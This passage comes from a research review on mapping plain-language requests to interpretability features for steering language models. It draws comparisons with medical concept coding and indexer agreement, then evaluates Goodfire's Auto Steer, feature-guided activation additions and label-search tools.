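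The study is weaker evidence that embeddings solve the synonym problem, because the language model saw each caption while writing the queries, and its queries probably share more words with the captions than an astronomer's would. A keyword search on Semantic Scholar put the right paper in the top 20 for only 11% of queries, but it searched titles and abstracts in a different and much larger collection. An embedding search over astronomy abstracts reached only 14%, so the difference can't be credited to embeddings alone. The choice of text to store also mattered a great deal. In a pilot with about 20,000 figures, adding the paper's title to each caption raised the share of targets in the top 20 from 49% to 91%. Having a language model rewrite the captions added almost nothing.

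Embeddings seem to handle most synonym mismatch as long as the request is specific and the stored descriptions contain enough information. Feature labels are much shorter than those descriptions, so they are less likely to contain enough.

A language model can recover some of the vague cases by reading the top results and reordering them. Tohfa and Villaescusa-Navarro tested this on 30 vague queries. The target was among the top 50 results for 14 of them, and reordering by the best model raised the number of targets in first place from one to eight. Reordering couldn't help with the other 16, because the target wasn't in the top 50. The sample is small, and the scoring is harsh because several other figures may fit a vague description just as well.

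The Bell study deliberately left out users with only a hazy idea of what they wanted, so its participants always had a definite object in mind. Someone who asks for "more encouraging" replies may not have decided between praise and reassurance, or may have decided but used a word that covers both. An embedding can bring up features for each, but better word matching can't settle the choice because the request doesn't contain the information needed to make it.

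### Asking the user a question back

In conversation, people deal with differences in word choice by settling on a term together. *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* (Brennan, 1996) describes experiments in which two people who couldn't see each other arranged identical sets of picture cards in the same order. When the set had several fish, they needed a longer name, such as "the rainbow fish". Later sets had only one fish, so "fish" would have been enough, but people still used exactly the same longer term 46% to 52% of the time. They were more likely to go back to the simple word with a new partner. Brennan's explanation is that a name is a proposal to see the object in a certain way, and once a partner accepts it, both tend to keep it.

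People also adopt a computer's words. In two further experiments, users asked questions about a small database, and the system sometimes replied with a different word. If a user asked about someone's "college", it might answer about their "school". Typing users switched to the system's word at the next opportunity after 37% of these replies, and speaking users after 58%. When the system first asked whether the user meant "school" by "college", the figures rose to 94% for typing users and 88% for speaking users.

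A steering tool could use people's tendency to adopt a computer's terms by asking, for example, "By encouraging, do you mean reassuring people after a mistake?" Users who started with different words would probably end up with the same one, which should raise consistency. But it might not reduce mapping error. "College" and "school" meant the same thing in the database, so switching words didn't change what users got, whereas a user who wanted praise but agreed to reassurance would get the wrong behavior. Brennan mentions a suggestion by Justina Ohaeri that people adopt a computer's terms to avoid errors, because they expect it to be inflexible. If so, a "yes" may only mean that the user thinks this is the closest the tool can get. It would be safer for the tool to offer several interpretations with a sample reply for each, so that users could choose the reply they want.

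Brennan also advises designers to have a system use only terms it can accept as input. For steering, that means asking only about behavior the tool has features for. Another recommendation is to record the terms each person has settled on and reuse them in later sessions. The record would be much less useful for anyone else, because in one of the card studies, people in different conversations chose the same term for the same common object only 10% of the time.

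## Assigning medical phrases to fixed concept codes

Doctors write much of a medical record in free text, but hospitals need data that a computer can count and search. Someone therefore has to read a phrase such as "heart attack" and record the code for the matching concept, "myocardial infarction". The lists of codes vary in size. The International Classification of Primary Care (ICPC-2), which family doctors use, has about 1,300 categories, and ICD-10, a version of the International Classification of Diseases, has more than 14,000. SNOMED CT, which covers diseases, procedures, anatomy and much else, has 368,285 active concepts. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) links many such vocabularies.

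Assigning medical phrases to fixed concept codes is the closest to choosing features of the human tasks with a long research record. A coder often has only a few words to match to one entry, whereas an indexer reads a whole article and assigns several terms. The median phrase was two words long in the Korean hospital records that Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) used in *Development and Validation of Human-AI Collaborative Workflow in SNOMED CT Mapping*.

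The coder has some advantages over a steering pipeline. A diagnosis refers to something more definite than "encouraging" does, and the coder can often use the rest of the record to clear up a doubtful phrase. Unlike a list of features, SNOMED CT also has a built-in hierarchy, so a coder who can't find an exact match can move up to a broader concept.

### How often coders agree

In 2006, Chiang and colleagues had three physicians code in SNOMED CT using two browsers, which are tools for looking up concepts. All three chose the same code 44% of the time with one browser and 53% with the other, according to *Qualitative analysis of manual annotations of clinical text with SNOMED CT* (Miñarro-Giménez, Martínez-Costa and colleagues, 2018). The browser seems to have affected their choices even though the list of concepts was the same.

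When three coders don't all agree, at most one of the three pairs can match. Average pairwise agreement was therefore between 44% and 63% with one browser and between 53% and 69% with the other. Agreement among MEDLINE's indexers was 48% for main headings.

Professional coders did no better. Andrews, Richesson and Krischer (2007), in *Variation of SNOMED CT Coding of Clinical Research Concepts Among Coding Experts*, sent 319 questions and answers from rare-disease research forms to three companies that sell coding services. The companies' choices showed no significant agreement, even with a very liberal definition of a match. Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues report that the companies chose the same concepts 33% of the time. The companies could also combine several codes into one expression, which gave them more ways to differ.

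Gaps in the vocabulary account for part of the disagreement. Hwang and colleagues (2006), in *Representation of ophthalmology concepts by electronic systems*, had three physicians code eye cases in five vocabularies. Complete agreement ranged from 12% to 44% overall, and from 33% to 64% for concepts that the vocabulary could express adequately.

Agreement can be much higher on a narrow task. In *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding*, Del-Pinto, Demetriou and colleagues (2025) asked two rheumatologists to code lines from the diagnosis lists in a rheumatology department's letters. The two had 291 lines in common, without knowing which, and chose exactly the same codes for 73% of them. They worked largely within their own specialty, with written guidelines, and only codes for diagnoses and other clinical findings counted. A panel later rated 98% of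 their codes as good or acceptable. The panel included both rheumatologists, so the rating may be generous, but it suggests that many of their disagreements were between two usable codes.

Coders can also agree on a code that experts would reject. Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues had two medically trained annotators code 231 phrases, and the two gave identical codes for only 67, or 29%. Two coding experts then reviewed the work and chose a reference answer for each phrase. Their answer differed from the annotators' shared answer for 17 of those 67 phrases.

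Coders can resolve all their disagreements through discussion. In *Visibility of Community Nursing Within an Administrative Health Classification System*, two coders matched 187 nursing concepts to a list of about 7,000. They agreed on 47% at first and on 100% after discussion. They probably disagreed partly because they understood "counseling", "advising", "education" and "emotional support" differently. A request that a model be "more encouraging to beginners" could involve any of these.

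### Five ways to miss the right code

Most of the errors that Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues traced came from the annotators, often through carelessness such as typing or pasting the wrong code, and have little bearing on software. The errors in the table are more relevant because they arise from how well a phrase matches the entries in a list. The medical examples are real, and the feature examples are invented.

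| Problem | Medical coding | Feature dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| No matching concept exists | SNOMED CT had no concept for "classic Hodgkin lymphoma" | No feature represents encouragement |
| The match is too broad or too narrow | A coder chose "disorder of colon" for "mild colitis" | The nearest features cover all positive remarks, or only praise for children's drawings |
| One phrase needs several codes | "Anxiety and depression" needs two | Reassurance, patience and simple wording have separate features |
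| A word has two senses | A coder read "MVT" as a multivitamin when it stood for three chemotherapy drugs | "Critical" fits features for finding fault and for medical emergencies |
| Two codes mean nearly the same | "Dorsopathies" and "disorders of back" are separate concepts | Several features have almost identical labels |

When the right concept is missing, a coder has to choose between a broader concept and a guess at a narrower one. For "classic Hodgkin lymphoma", annotators could choose a parent concept or one of 18 more specific ones. A pipeline that translates behavior requests into feature selections has to make the same choice without a hierarchy that shows which features are broader. It also has to detect that the right feature is missing, because a search for the nearest labels returns results even when none of them fits.

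A broader code is only sometimes an acceptable substitute for the exact one. Del-Pinto and colleagues' panel accepted "tenosynovitis" for "left side perineal tenosynovitis" but rejected "disorder of colon" for "mild colitis", even though it was only one step from the right answer in the hierarchy. Of the few code sets that the panel rejected, 60% were within three steps of the right answer. Closeness in the hierarchy is therefore not a reliable sign that a substitute is acceptable, and researchers should be equally careful about crediting a feature for being near the right one.

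The rheumatologists agreed least on phrases that needed several codes. Their codes matched exactly on 82% of lines with a single finding and 8% of lines with several. These figures somewhat exaggerate the difference, because a line counted as "single" only if both coders gave it one code. If one coder gave one code and the other gave two, the line counted as "several" and could not match. Still, a multi-part request is likely to produce less consistent selections than a simple one, since two runs can differ in how many features they select as well as which ones.

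In SNOMED CT, coders can express some meanings that have no code of their own by attaching qualifiers to a concept, such as its severity or the side of the body. Adding a model's features together does not make one feature qualify another. If a pipeline raises a feature for encouragement and another for beginners, the model may become more encouraging and also talk more about beginners, because the sum does not represent "encouraging when the user is a beginner".

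In *Coding Systems for Clinical Decision Support*, covering one drug concept required a median of 108 SNOMED CT codes. Model features could create the same problem when they split into narrower ones in larger dictionaries, and a pipeline that returned only the best match would then capture a small part of the concept.

Words with more than one sense are easier to handle if the list shows which sense each entry has. A search of SNOMED CT for "cold" can return three terms with very different meanings, and SNOMED International's *Appendix 1 User Experience of SNOMED CT* recommends displaying each concept's full name so that users can tell them apart. Feature labels have no such standard form. If a label were just "critical", it would not be enough for the pipeline to determine the sense, although the texts that activate the feature would usually make it clear.

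Near-duplicates can mislead coders who are confident that they have found the right concept. Vikström, Skånér and colleagues (2007), in *Mapping the categories of the Swedish primary health care version of ICD-10*, had two coders match 972 diagnostic categories to SNOMED CT. For "hallux valgus", a deformity of the big toe, one coder chose "hallux valgus" and the other "acquired hallux valgus". In medical records, the main consequence is that a search for one code misses patients recorded under the other. The consequences are harder to predict with model features, because two features that look alike can differ greatly in how well they steer the model.

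### Software that assigns codes

Early software assigned concepts by matching words. The National Library of Medicine's MetaMap broke a text into phrases, generated variants of each phrase, and scored UMLS concepts by how closely their names matched. *Automatic medical encoding with SNOMED categories* (2008) describes a tool that combined pattern matching with a word-based search. More than 80% of its top results were correct, but the developers had not yet tested it on clinical cases that people had coded directly in SNOMED CT.

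Language models did badly at first when they had to produce codes from memory. In *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024) gave models the official description of a billing code and asked for the code. GPT-4 did best, giving the exact code for 46% of ICD-9 codes, 34% of ICD-10 codes and 50% of procedure codes. Models did better on codes that the hospital in the study used often.

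Training a model on the code list largely fixes this problem. In *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 74,260 pairs of ICD-10 codes and descriptions, which raised exact matches from under 1% to 97%. On real clinical notes, the figure was 69% after more training on varied wording, so interpreting what a doctor wrote is evidently harder than knowing the list.

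Without such training, newer models still invent codes. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, gave three models hospital discharge summaries with the relevant phrases already marked. Between 14% and 19% of the SNOMED CT codes the models produced did not exist in the current US edition. Claude Opus 4.6, the most accurate of the three, gave the right code 45% of the time. The team's own commercial software supplied many of the reference answers, so some codes marked wrong may have been reasonable alternatives, but this doesn't affect the count of nonexistent codes.

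A steering pipeline could hardly rely on a model to recall feature numbers from memory, because the numbers are arbitrary and a model cannot have learned the numbering of a dictionary that appeared after its training. Studies in which software first retrieves a list of candidates from the vocabulary are therefore more relevant.

de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models as medical code selectors*, tested this arrangement with 437 Brazilian Portuguese phrases that users had typed into a search engine for ICPC-2 codes. The search engine compared embeddings and returned between 10 and 200 candidates, and a language model then chose one code or none. GPT-4o working from memory had an F1 of 0.43. Simply taking the first search result gave 0.80, and the best of 33 models choosing from the results reached 0.87. Most of the improvement therefore came from the search.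 Each model ran only once, so the scores give no indication of how often a second run would return the same code.

For 49% of the wrong codes, the candidates included a correct code but the model chose another. For another 35%, the phrase was too vague to have a correct code, and the model should have returned nothing. The search had missed the correct code in the remaining 16%, and even a perfect search would have raised the scores by only about four points. The models' tendency to return a code even when none is correct is a particular concern for steering, since vague requests are common and some concepts have no feature. Someone who asks for an unavailable behavior would probably get an unrelated feature instead of a warning.

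Retrieval worked far less well for Born and colleagues, who gave each model the five SNOMED CT concepts whose official names were closest to a phrase. Invented codes almost disappeared, but the share of correct codes that Claude Opus 4.6 found fell from 55%, when it picked out the phrases and supplied codes from memory, to 25% with retrieval. Another measure, based on overlap in the marked text, rose from 9% to 15%, but both results were still poor.

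The Brazilian search covered 73,563 expressions for about 1,300 codes, or nearly 57 per code, including slang and acronyms. Born and colleagues' search used official names from a much larger vocabulary, and many of the phrases models struggled with were laboratory abbreviations such as "MCV". The tasks also differed, since Born and colleagues' models had to find the phrases in long documents. Still, the contrast fits the Bell Laboratories finding that a system works better when it stores many names for each object. A feature dictionary usually has one short label per feature, so it is more like Born and colleagues' search, which did badly.

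People can correct some of a search's errors. Lee and colleagues compared three ways of coding 2,261 Korean and English phrases. In their pipeline, a language model translated the text and expanded abbreviations, and an embedding search then ranked the SNOMED CT concepts. The top result was correct for 70% of phrases, and at least one of the top five was correct for 87%. Three health information managers chose a correct first code 84% of the time without the pipeline and 87% of the time with its suggestions. They always worked without the suggestions first and with them about four months later, so practice could account for some of that small gain.

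These scores are also lenient, because about half the phrases needed more than one code and any correct code counted. On a measure that required the full set of codes, the managers scored 63% alone and 67% with suggestions, and the pipeline scored 62%. For steering, the results support showing users a short list of candidate features when the request is simple, but the support is weaker for requests that need several features.

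Shared suggestions can make people more consistent too. In *Web-Based Information Infrastructure Increases the Interrater Reliability of Medical Coders* (Varghese, Sandmann and Dugas, 2018), six medical experts coded 602 items in UMLS and agreed more when they used a common tool that suggested codes.

### Why tables of equivalents disappointed

A table of equivalents is meant to avoid coding everything twice when two vocabularies cover the same subjects. It lists each term in one vocabulary beside its counterpart in the other, so that a machine can convert existing records. Painter studied the idea in 1963 and concluded that such tables were "at present of little value", as Stevens recounts in *Automatic Indexing*. Even within the broadest system Painter examined, only 30% of terms had equivalents.

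One obstacle was that vocabularies divide subjects differently, which a list of one-to-one replacements cannot handle. A term in one vocabulary might cover two terms in the other, or the reverse. Some systems also used a single heading for a subject where others expected searchers to combine several simple terms.

The other obstacle was inconsistent indexing. A table can convert terms correctly only if indexers in both systems use their terms consistently. If 30% of terms had an equivalent, and indexers in the second system used the expected term half the time, conversion would reproduce their choices for only about 15% of terms. Painter therefore argued that a useful table needs both high equivalence between terms and highly consistent indexing.

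Equivalence can be much higher when the target vocabulary is large and detailed. One of Vikström and colleagues' two coders judged that 85% of the Swedish diagnostic categories had a complete match in SNOMED CT, and the other judged that 88% did. Coverage also varies widely between vocabularies. In *How to design a registry for undiagnosed patients*, SNOMED CT could correctly code 98% of 80 medical terms, compared with 73% for a vocabulary of human traits and symptoms and 31% for LOINC, which is mainly for laboratory tests and other measurements.

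The developers of a steering tool might build a similar table that maps common requests to features. Everyone who asked for "encouraging" replies would then get the same features, and the tool wouldn't have to search again each time. Both of Painter's conditions would still apply, because the dictionary would need a suitable feature for each request and the people compiling the table would need to agree on which one. The developers would also need a new table for every new dictionary, though they could test each row by steering the model with it.

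## Goodfire's Auto Steer: features chosen from a one-line request

Auto Steer selected features afresh for whatever the user typed, without a table of common requests. Goodfire released it in December 2024 as part of Ember, a hosted service that let customers change the features of two Meta models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Finding the right features and strengths by hand is hard in a model as large as the 70B, and Goodfire wanted a short prompt to be enough.

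By February 2026 the company had deprecated the interface and API, according to an update to Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*. It now offers Silico, an agent and workspace for designing and debugging models, and customers can request access, according to Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software*. The dictionaries behind Ember are public (Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*). Researchers could use them to build a similar pipeline, but they would have to write the selection steps themselves.

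### From a request to a list of edits

Goodfire's documentation page for Auto Steer describes a four-step pipeline. The pipeline generated example texts with and without the requested behavior, identified the features that best distinguished the two sets, worked out a value for each feature (typically between −1 and 1), and returned the features and values as a set of edits to the model.

For "be more encouraging to beginners", the examples might be pairs of replies to someone with broken code, one warm and one curt. A feature that is active on the warm replies and inactive on the curt ones would stand out even if its label mentioned only punctuation. This is an advantage for requests about tone, where labels may be unreliable.

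The drawback is that the pipeline chooses features from the examples rather than the request, so it can't distinguish the requested behavior from anything else that differs between the two sets. Goodfire also offered the comparison step as a separate function, which took two sets of conversations and returned five features for each by default. The sample code in Goodfire's *Accessing Features* uses it to find features for formal and informal writing. The user's message is "Hi how are you?" in both conversations, but the formal reply begins "I'm doing well" and the informal one begins "Arr my spirits be high". A feature that separates those replies could represent informality or pirates, and one pair of replies isn't enough to tell which. The code is only there to show how to call the function, but an automatic example writer could introduce the same ambiguity.

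Goodfire advised users to write clear, specific descriptions, test the edits, and adjust the number of features to the precision they needed. It also suggested conditional edits for behavior that depends on context. These could help with the words "to beginners", which plain steering ignores, by raising the encouragement features only while features for beginners were active. An example in Goodfire's *Quickstart* similarly raises joke features when the conversation turns to pirates. A companion function could choose the features for the condition from a short description, but the user would then rely on two automatic selections, and a mistake in either could spoil the result.

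Goodfire removed about 30% of the features in the 8B dictionary and 3.5% of those in the 70B dictionary, either because it considered them harmful or because they were never active. When a request called for a removed feature, Auto Steer could select only similar ones.

### A published method with comparable steps

Goodfire's documentation describes the steps without formulas. A method with similar steps and full details comes from Soo, Guang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*. They wrote the examples for each goal and averaged each feature's activity over the tokens and texts in each set. They then subtracted one average from the other:

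v = (average activity on desired texts) − (average activity on undesired texts)

The result, v, has one entry per feature. A large positive entry means the feature is much more active on the desired texts. Soo and colleagues then set the entries to zero for features that are active more than 1% of the time, because such features tend to dominate the difference without being specific to the goal. They did the same for features that respond most strongly to the special token at the start of every text. They kept only the few largest of the remaining entries.

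Adding one feature's direction to a model can also change the activity of other features. To account for these side effects, Soo and colleagues next used an existing linear formula that predicts the changes from the added vector. They worked backward to find a vector whose predicted effects match the chosen entries of v, then steered with it.

The tests covered nine goals, including anger, praise and weddings, on Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. A language model rated each short completion from 0 to 1 for behavior and for coherence, and the score was the product of the two ratings. On the smaller model, the method averaged 0.47, compared with 0.14 for steering with the direction of one hand-picked feature. On the larger model, the averages were 0.40 and 0.23.

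Most of that gap comes from correcting for side effects, not from better feature selection. When Soo and colleagues applied the same correction to the same hand-picked feature, the averages rose to 0.37 and 0.35. Choosing several features from examples therefore added about 0.10 on the smaller model and 0.05 on the larger one. Even these gains may overstate the benefit of automatic selection, because the researchers tried keeping between one and eight features for each goal and used the number that scored best. On the larger model, the method scored highest on only four of the nine goals.

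### What the examples bring with them

Soo and colleagues list features for "praise", which is close in meaning to encouragement. The feature with the largest value, 3.13, is labeled as sentence starters and transitional phrases. A feature for positive feedback and encouragement is second, at 2.06. Mathematical notation is fifth, and another feature for encouragement and validation is tenth. A pipeline that returned the top five would include mathematical notation and miss the second encouragement feature.

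A feature with an odd label may still suit the request. The sentence-starter feature would have been selected no matter how many features the team kept, yet praise had the second-highest score of the nine goals on the smaller model.

For "conspiracy", one of the top five features on the larger model is for the word "the", probably because "the" appears in nine of the ten desired texts, such as "The deep state" and "Connect the dots", but in only two of the ten undesired ones. Among the features that were more active on the undesired texts is one for weather, and one of those texts is about a weather forecast. Soo and colleagues found that these negative entries depended heavily on the choice of undesired examples and often made steering worse, so they left them out of the main tests. Their undesired examples included "Let's play secret santa" and a text about a friend's job in government,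 presumably so that the words "secret" and "government" wouldn't be enough to mark a text as conspiratorial.

More recent work has run into the same difficulty. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) used contrasting prompts to find features for personas. For a "quantitative" persona, the top features included one for citing research and statistics, but also one for mixed safety refusals and borderline harmful content. The paper attributes some of this noise to unintended differences in style between the two sets of responses. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes a subtler case, in which a feature that only detects "wait" can separate reasoning from other text because written-out reasoning often contains words like it. Similarly, a search for encouragement features might select one that only detects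 exclamation marks.

These accidental differences can also make selections less consistent between runs. If a language model writes new examples on every run, the features that represent the behavior should mostly recur, while the accidental ones change with the wording. Suppose two runs each return five features, three of them shared and two of them accidents of that run's examples. Hooper's measure would give 3/7, or 43%, a little below the 48% that MEDLINE's indexers reached on main headings. Real runs could score higher or lower. Using more examples per request should help, because accidental differences tend to average out unless the example writer repeats the same habit throughout the set.

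*CorrSteer* (2025) raises a different objection to choosing features from texts the model reads. Those features may not reflect what happens while the model writes, and steering has to change what it writes.

### Fourteen requests and 171 exam questions

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) ran the main independent test of Auto Steer in *Mind the Performance Gap*. They wrote 14 requests, such as to be funny, concise and direct, or empathetic and supportive. They paired each request with 171 multiple-choice questions, three from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a standard benchmark, and asked the two Llama models to reason step by step before answering. They tested each pair with the request left out as a control, with the request in the prompt, with the request given to Auto Steer, and with both, which gave 9,576 answers per model.

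GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated every answer from 1 to 5 for coherence and for how well it fit the request.

| Model and condition | Behavior | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, control | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64% |
| 8B, prompt | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66% |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46% |
| 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.5 | 53% |
| 70B, control | 3.09 | 4.9 | 86% |
| 70B, prompt | 3.11 | 4.9 | 87% |
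| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73% |
| 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79% |

Auto Steer changed behavior more than prompting did, but it made responses much less coherent and accurate. Part of the drop in accuracy may reflect missing answers, because Sprejer and colleagues counted a response as wrong if it lacked the required answer tag. Prompting was also a weak baseline, raising the 70B model's behavior score by only 0.02, perhaps because the instructions about reasoning and answer format limited how much the model could change its manner.

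Scores differed widely between requests, which the averages don't show. Exam questions already call for a formal, analytical style, so the control answers scored 4.9 for "professional" and about 4 or more for "diplomatic", "analytical" and "technical". The scoring criteria can also reward an ordinary good answer. For "persuasive and socially influential", two of the five points went to a clear, logical argument. For these requests, a completely wrong selection of features could still get a high score if it didn't damage the answer.

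The more informative requests are for traits that the control answers lacked. Those answers scored between 1.0 and 1.2 for "humorous", "emotional", "empathetic" and "motivational". Auto Steer typically raised these scores to between 4 and 5, so the pipeline evidently found features related to the requests. If all four scores reached at least 4 on the 8B model, they rose by more than 11 points in total, but the total gain across all 14 requests was under 8. The other ten scores must then have fallen by about 0.4 points each on average, so Auto Steer probably made the model worse at some of the behaviors it was supposed to increase.

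Most individual scores were near 1 or 5. Sprejer and colleagues suggest that steering either works completely or fails completely for most combinations of request and question. That is what one would expect if the pipeline either found the right features or missed them. But the pattern appears in every condition, and the unsteered control answers already scored near 5 for "professional" and 1 for "humorous", so at least some of the clustering comes from the mix of requests. Separate scores for each request would be better evidence of whether feature selection is responsible. If Auto Steer made one selection per request and used it for all 171 questions, a bad selection should lower nearly all the scores for that request. A mixture of 1s and 5s for one request would need another explanation, such as some questions being harder to steer on.

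Auto Steer did worst on the request "educational and accessible", one of the closest to helping a beginner. It cut the 8B model's accuracy on these questions from 66% to 25%, about what random guessing would achieve with four options, and coherence fell to 1.7. The 70B model still got 62% right. Adding the request to the prompt alongside Auto Steer brought the 8B model's accuracy back up to 51%.

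Prompting for the same 14 behaviors did not reduce overall accuracy. Sprejer and colleagues conclude that the steering mechanism, rather than the behaviors themselves, caused most of the damage. Their conclusion is reasonable, but the mechanism includes both the choice of features and their strengths.

### Wrong features or too much strength

The 25% for "educational" has at least two possible explanations. Auto Steer may have picked the wrong features, such as ones for classroom worksheets, so that the model wrote exercises instead of answering the question. Or it may have picked good features and raised them too far. Sprejer and colleagues tested the whole pipeline at its default strength, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is correct.

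Other experiments show that excessive strength alone can do this kind of damage. Goodfire steered the 70B model with a single feature for pirate speech, clearly the right one, and asked about the Andromeda Galaxy. Traces of pirate speech appeared at a strength of 0.4, and the style changed fully at around 0.5. At 0.6 most of the facts were still correct, but at 1.0, which is within the usual range, many were wrong and the model began to use nautical units such as knots. By 1.4 every factual claim was wrong. The language model that judged the answers for coherence and pirate speech still gave these answers high scores.

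Soo and colleagues compared four ways of building a steering vector and found that MMLU accuracy on the smaller Gemma model stayed near normal below a strength of 50, then fell sharply between 50 and 150 for all four. The best strength for "conspiracy" on the larger Gemma model was 120. Strengths on different models aren't directly comparable, but tuning for behavior on short, open-ended texts could easily produce a setting that badly lowers exam accuracy. In 2024 Anthropic tested 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet and found that MMLU accuracy stayed close to normal for all of them within the same moderate range of strengths.

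Together, these results make excessive strength the more likely cause of most of the lost accuracy. They are much weaker evidence about whether the features were right, because wrong features at a moderate strength might fail to produce the behavior without reducing accuracy.

*Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) treats three tasks separately: finding the features, setting their scale and checking whether they fit the topic well enough. An evaluation of Auto Steer could do the same. The simplest extra condition would keep the selected features and multiply all their values by, say, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, which would change the overall strength but not the proportions between the features. If "educational" worked at half strength without the loss of accuracy, that would show that the default strength had caused the loss.

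If no strength worked, the most likely cause would be the chosen features, but the dictionary might also have no good features for the request. Researchers could check this by testing a second selection, ideally the best they could find, over the same range of strengths. If the second selection worked at some strength and Auto Steer's never did, that would be good evidence of mapping error. If both failed, the problem would more likely be the dictionary or steering itself.

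A small pilot in January 2025 compared Auto Steer with another way of selecting features, but did not test a range of strengths. It used ten requests with 30 prompts each on the same two Llama models. In the alternative method, a search of the feature labels returned ten candidates, and Llama 3.3 70B picked three and set their strengths. On the 70B model, these selections generally beat Auto Steer's on both behavior and coherence. Auto Steer may have missed better features, but the difference could also be due to Llama 3.3 70B choosing lower strengths.

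In the pilot, unlike in the later study, prompting matched or beat Auto Steer on most behaviors. The pilot's prompts were mostly open-ended, such as requests for stories, explanations or advice, and may have given the models more room to follow an instruction about manner than the later study's exam questions did. It can also be hard to diagnose a steering failure from the output. In one case, the request was for more creativity and the prompt asked for a story about a magical forest, but the model mostly repeated words like "ideas" and "creative". Auto Steer may have picked features for the topic of creativity instead of for creative writing, or it may have picked a suitable feature and steered it too strongly. A rerun at half the strength could have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

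## Finding features by searching their written labels

Auto Steer chose features by their activity on example texts, not by their labels. The alternative method in the January 2025 pilot searched the labels and generally did better on the larger model. Label search needs no example texts, so accidental differences between them can't affect the selection. But it can find a feature only if the label describes it in terms close to the request, which is a weakness for requests about tone.

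### Ranking labels by similarity to the request

The search relies on text embeddings. An embedding model processes every feature label once, in advance. When a request arrives, the model computes an embedding q for it, and the software compares q with each label's embedding l:

similarity = (q · l) / (‖q‖ ‖l‖)

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The software ranks the labels by similarity, and a person or a language model chooses from the top of the list.

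In EasySteer, an open-source steering toolkit by Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), the user describes a concept, reads the labels that the search returns and picks one feature. The toolkit then steers with that feature's column of the decoder. The experiments cover the toolkit's speed and other ways of finding a direction, but not how often users choose a suitable feature.

*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that gives the user more help. It covers 16,384 features in each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, with about 426,000 labels in total from Neuronpedia, a public directory of features. Because each layer has its own dictionary, the tool also suggests which layer to use. It counts how many of the 10, 100 and 1,000 labels closest to the request belong to each layer, ranks the layers on each count and averages the three ranks. This favors layers whose labels resemble the request,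 which may not be the layers where steering works best.

Li and colleagues use "interest" as an example of an ambiguous query because it could refer to interest rates, hobbies or attention. ConceptViz therefore has GPT-4o suggest a more specific query. For "plant", it suggested "words related to plant and its associations with cultivation, agriculture". More labels were close to this query than to "plant" alone, and the user accepted it. The suggestion also limited "plant" to one meaning, so a user looking for features about factories would have had to notice and reject it.

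The search computes a single embedding for the whole request, so for "Be more encouraging to beginners", the closest labels could easily be about tutorials for beginners instead of encouragement. Splitting the request into concepts and searching for each one would avoid this, but it requires a way to identify the concepts.

### Checking the choice before using it

ConceptViz lets users test a feature on their own texts and use it to steer the model. In the "plant" example, the user chose a feature labeled "references to plants and plant-related topics". The feature was also highly active on a text that used "plant" to mean a factory, so it responds at least partly to the word itself. Raising the feature produced more text about plants and suppressing it produced less, which seems to support the botanical meaning, but the prompt was about walking into a beautiful garden, which already favors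 that meaning. A prompt about a car company would have been a harder test.

Typing in test words can also separate features that look alike. A search for "superhero" led the user to one feature that was strongly active on superheroes' names and another nearby. The second was active on film franchises such as Harry Potter but not on Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend. The user concluded that the first represented heroes in general and the second only characters from entertainment franchises.

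In a 20-minute session, Li and colleagues also asked 12 computer science students to find the one feature most relevant to "negative emotions". They report only the students' ratings and comments, so readers can't calculate what share of the 66 possible pairs of students chose the same feature. That share would have been a direct measure of consistency, comparable with the agreement rates for medical coders. The students gave the query view an average of 4.5 out of 5 for helping them refine their queries, but this rating doesn't measure whether they chose the same feature.

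### Ten concepts and twenty features

Farhang, Erickson and Yue, in *Optimized Semantic Steering via Sparse Autoencoder Adapters*, automated the whole process, including the step of deciding which concepts to search for. They wanted Llama 3.1 8B to answer test questions more accurately, and they used three tasks:

- XWinograd, in which the model fills in a blank using common sense
- XNLI, in which it decides how two statements are logically related
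- Amazon reviews, which it classifies as positive or negative

For each task, Claude Sonnet 4 read 24 example questions with their answers and wrote ten concepts that should help with similar questions. It phrased them as instructions to an assistant on how to think or respond. Goodfire's label search then returned the two closest features for each concept from a dictionary of 65,536. Nobody inspected the resulting 20 features by hand.

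An optimizer set each feature's strength between −0.3 and 0.3. It tried 100 combinations, using the results of earlier trials to choose later ones. It scored each combination by accuracy on up to 500 training questions and dropped unpromising ones early. Farhang and colleagues then tested the three best combinations on new questions. As a baseline, they ran the same optimizer on 20 features chosen at random.

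On XWinograd, the features from the label search generalized to new questions much better than random features, and the steered model beat the unsteered one. On XNLI, two of the three combinations beat the unsteered model. The gain on Amazon reviews was small, probably because Llama was already within a percentage point of GPT-4.1-mini, which did far better than Llama on the other tasks.

Testing on new questions matters because tuning can produce apparent gains by luck. With 500 questions and a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about two percentage points, so the best of 100 equally good combinations would typically score about five points too high on the training questions. Random features can benefit from the same luck, but those gains should disappear on new questions. The XWinograd result is therefore reasonable evidence that labels carry useful information about what a feature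 does.

Beating a random set of 20 features is weak evidence that the search found the right ones. Nearly all features in a random set will have nothing to do with the task, so a search that was only roughly right could beat them. A harder baseline would be the features ranked third and fourth for each concept, or the features the search returned for another task. If those did equally well after tuning, the exact choice would not matter much.

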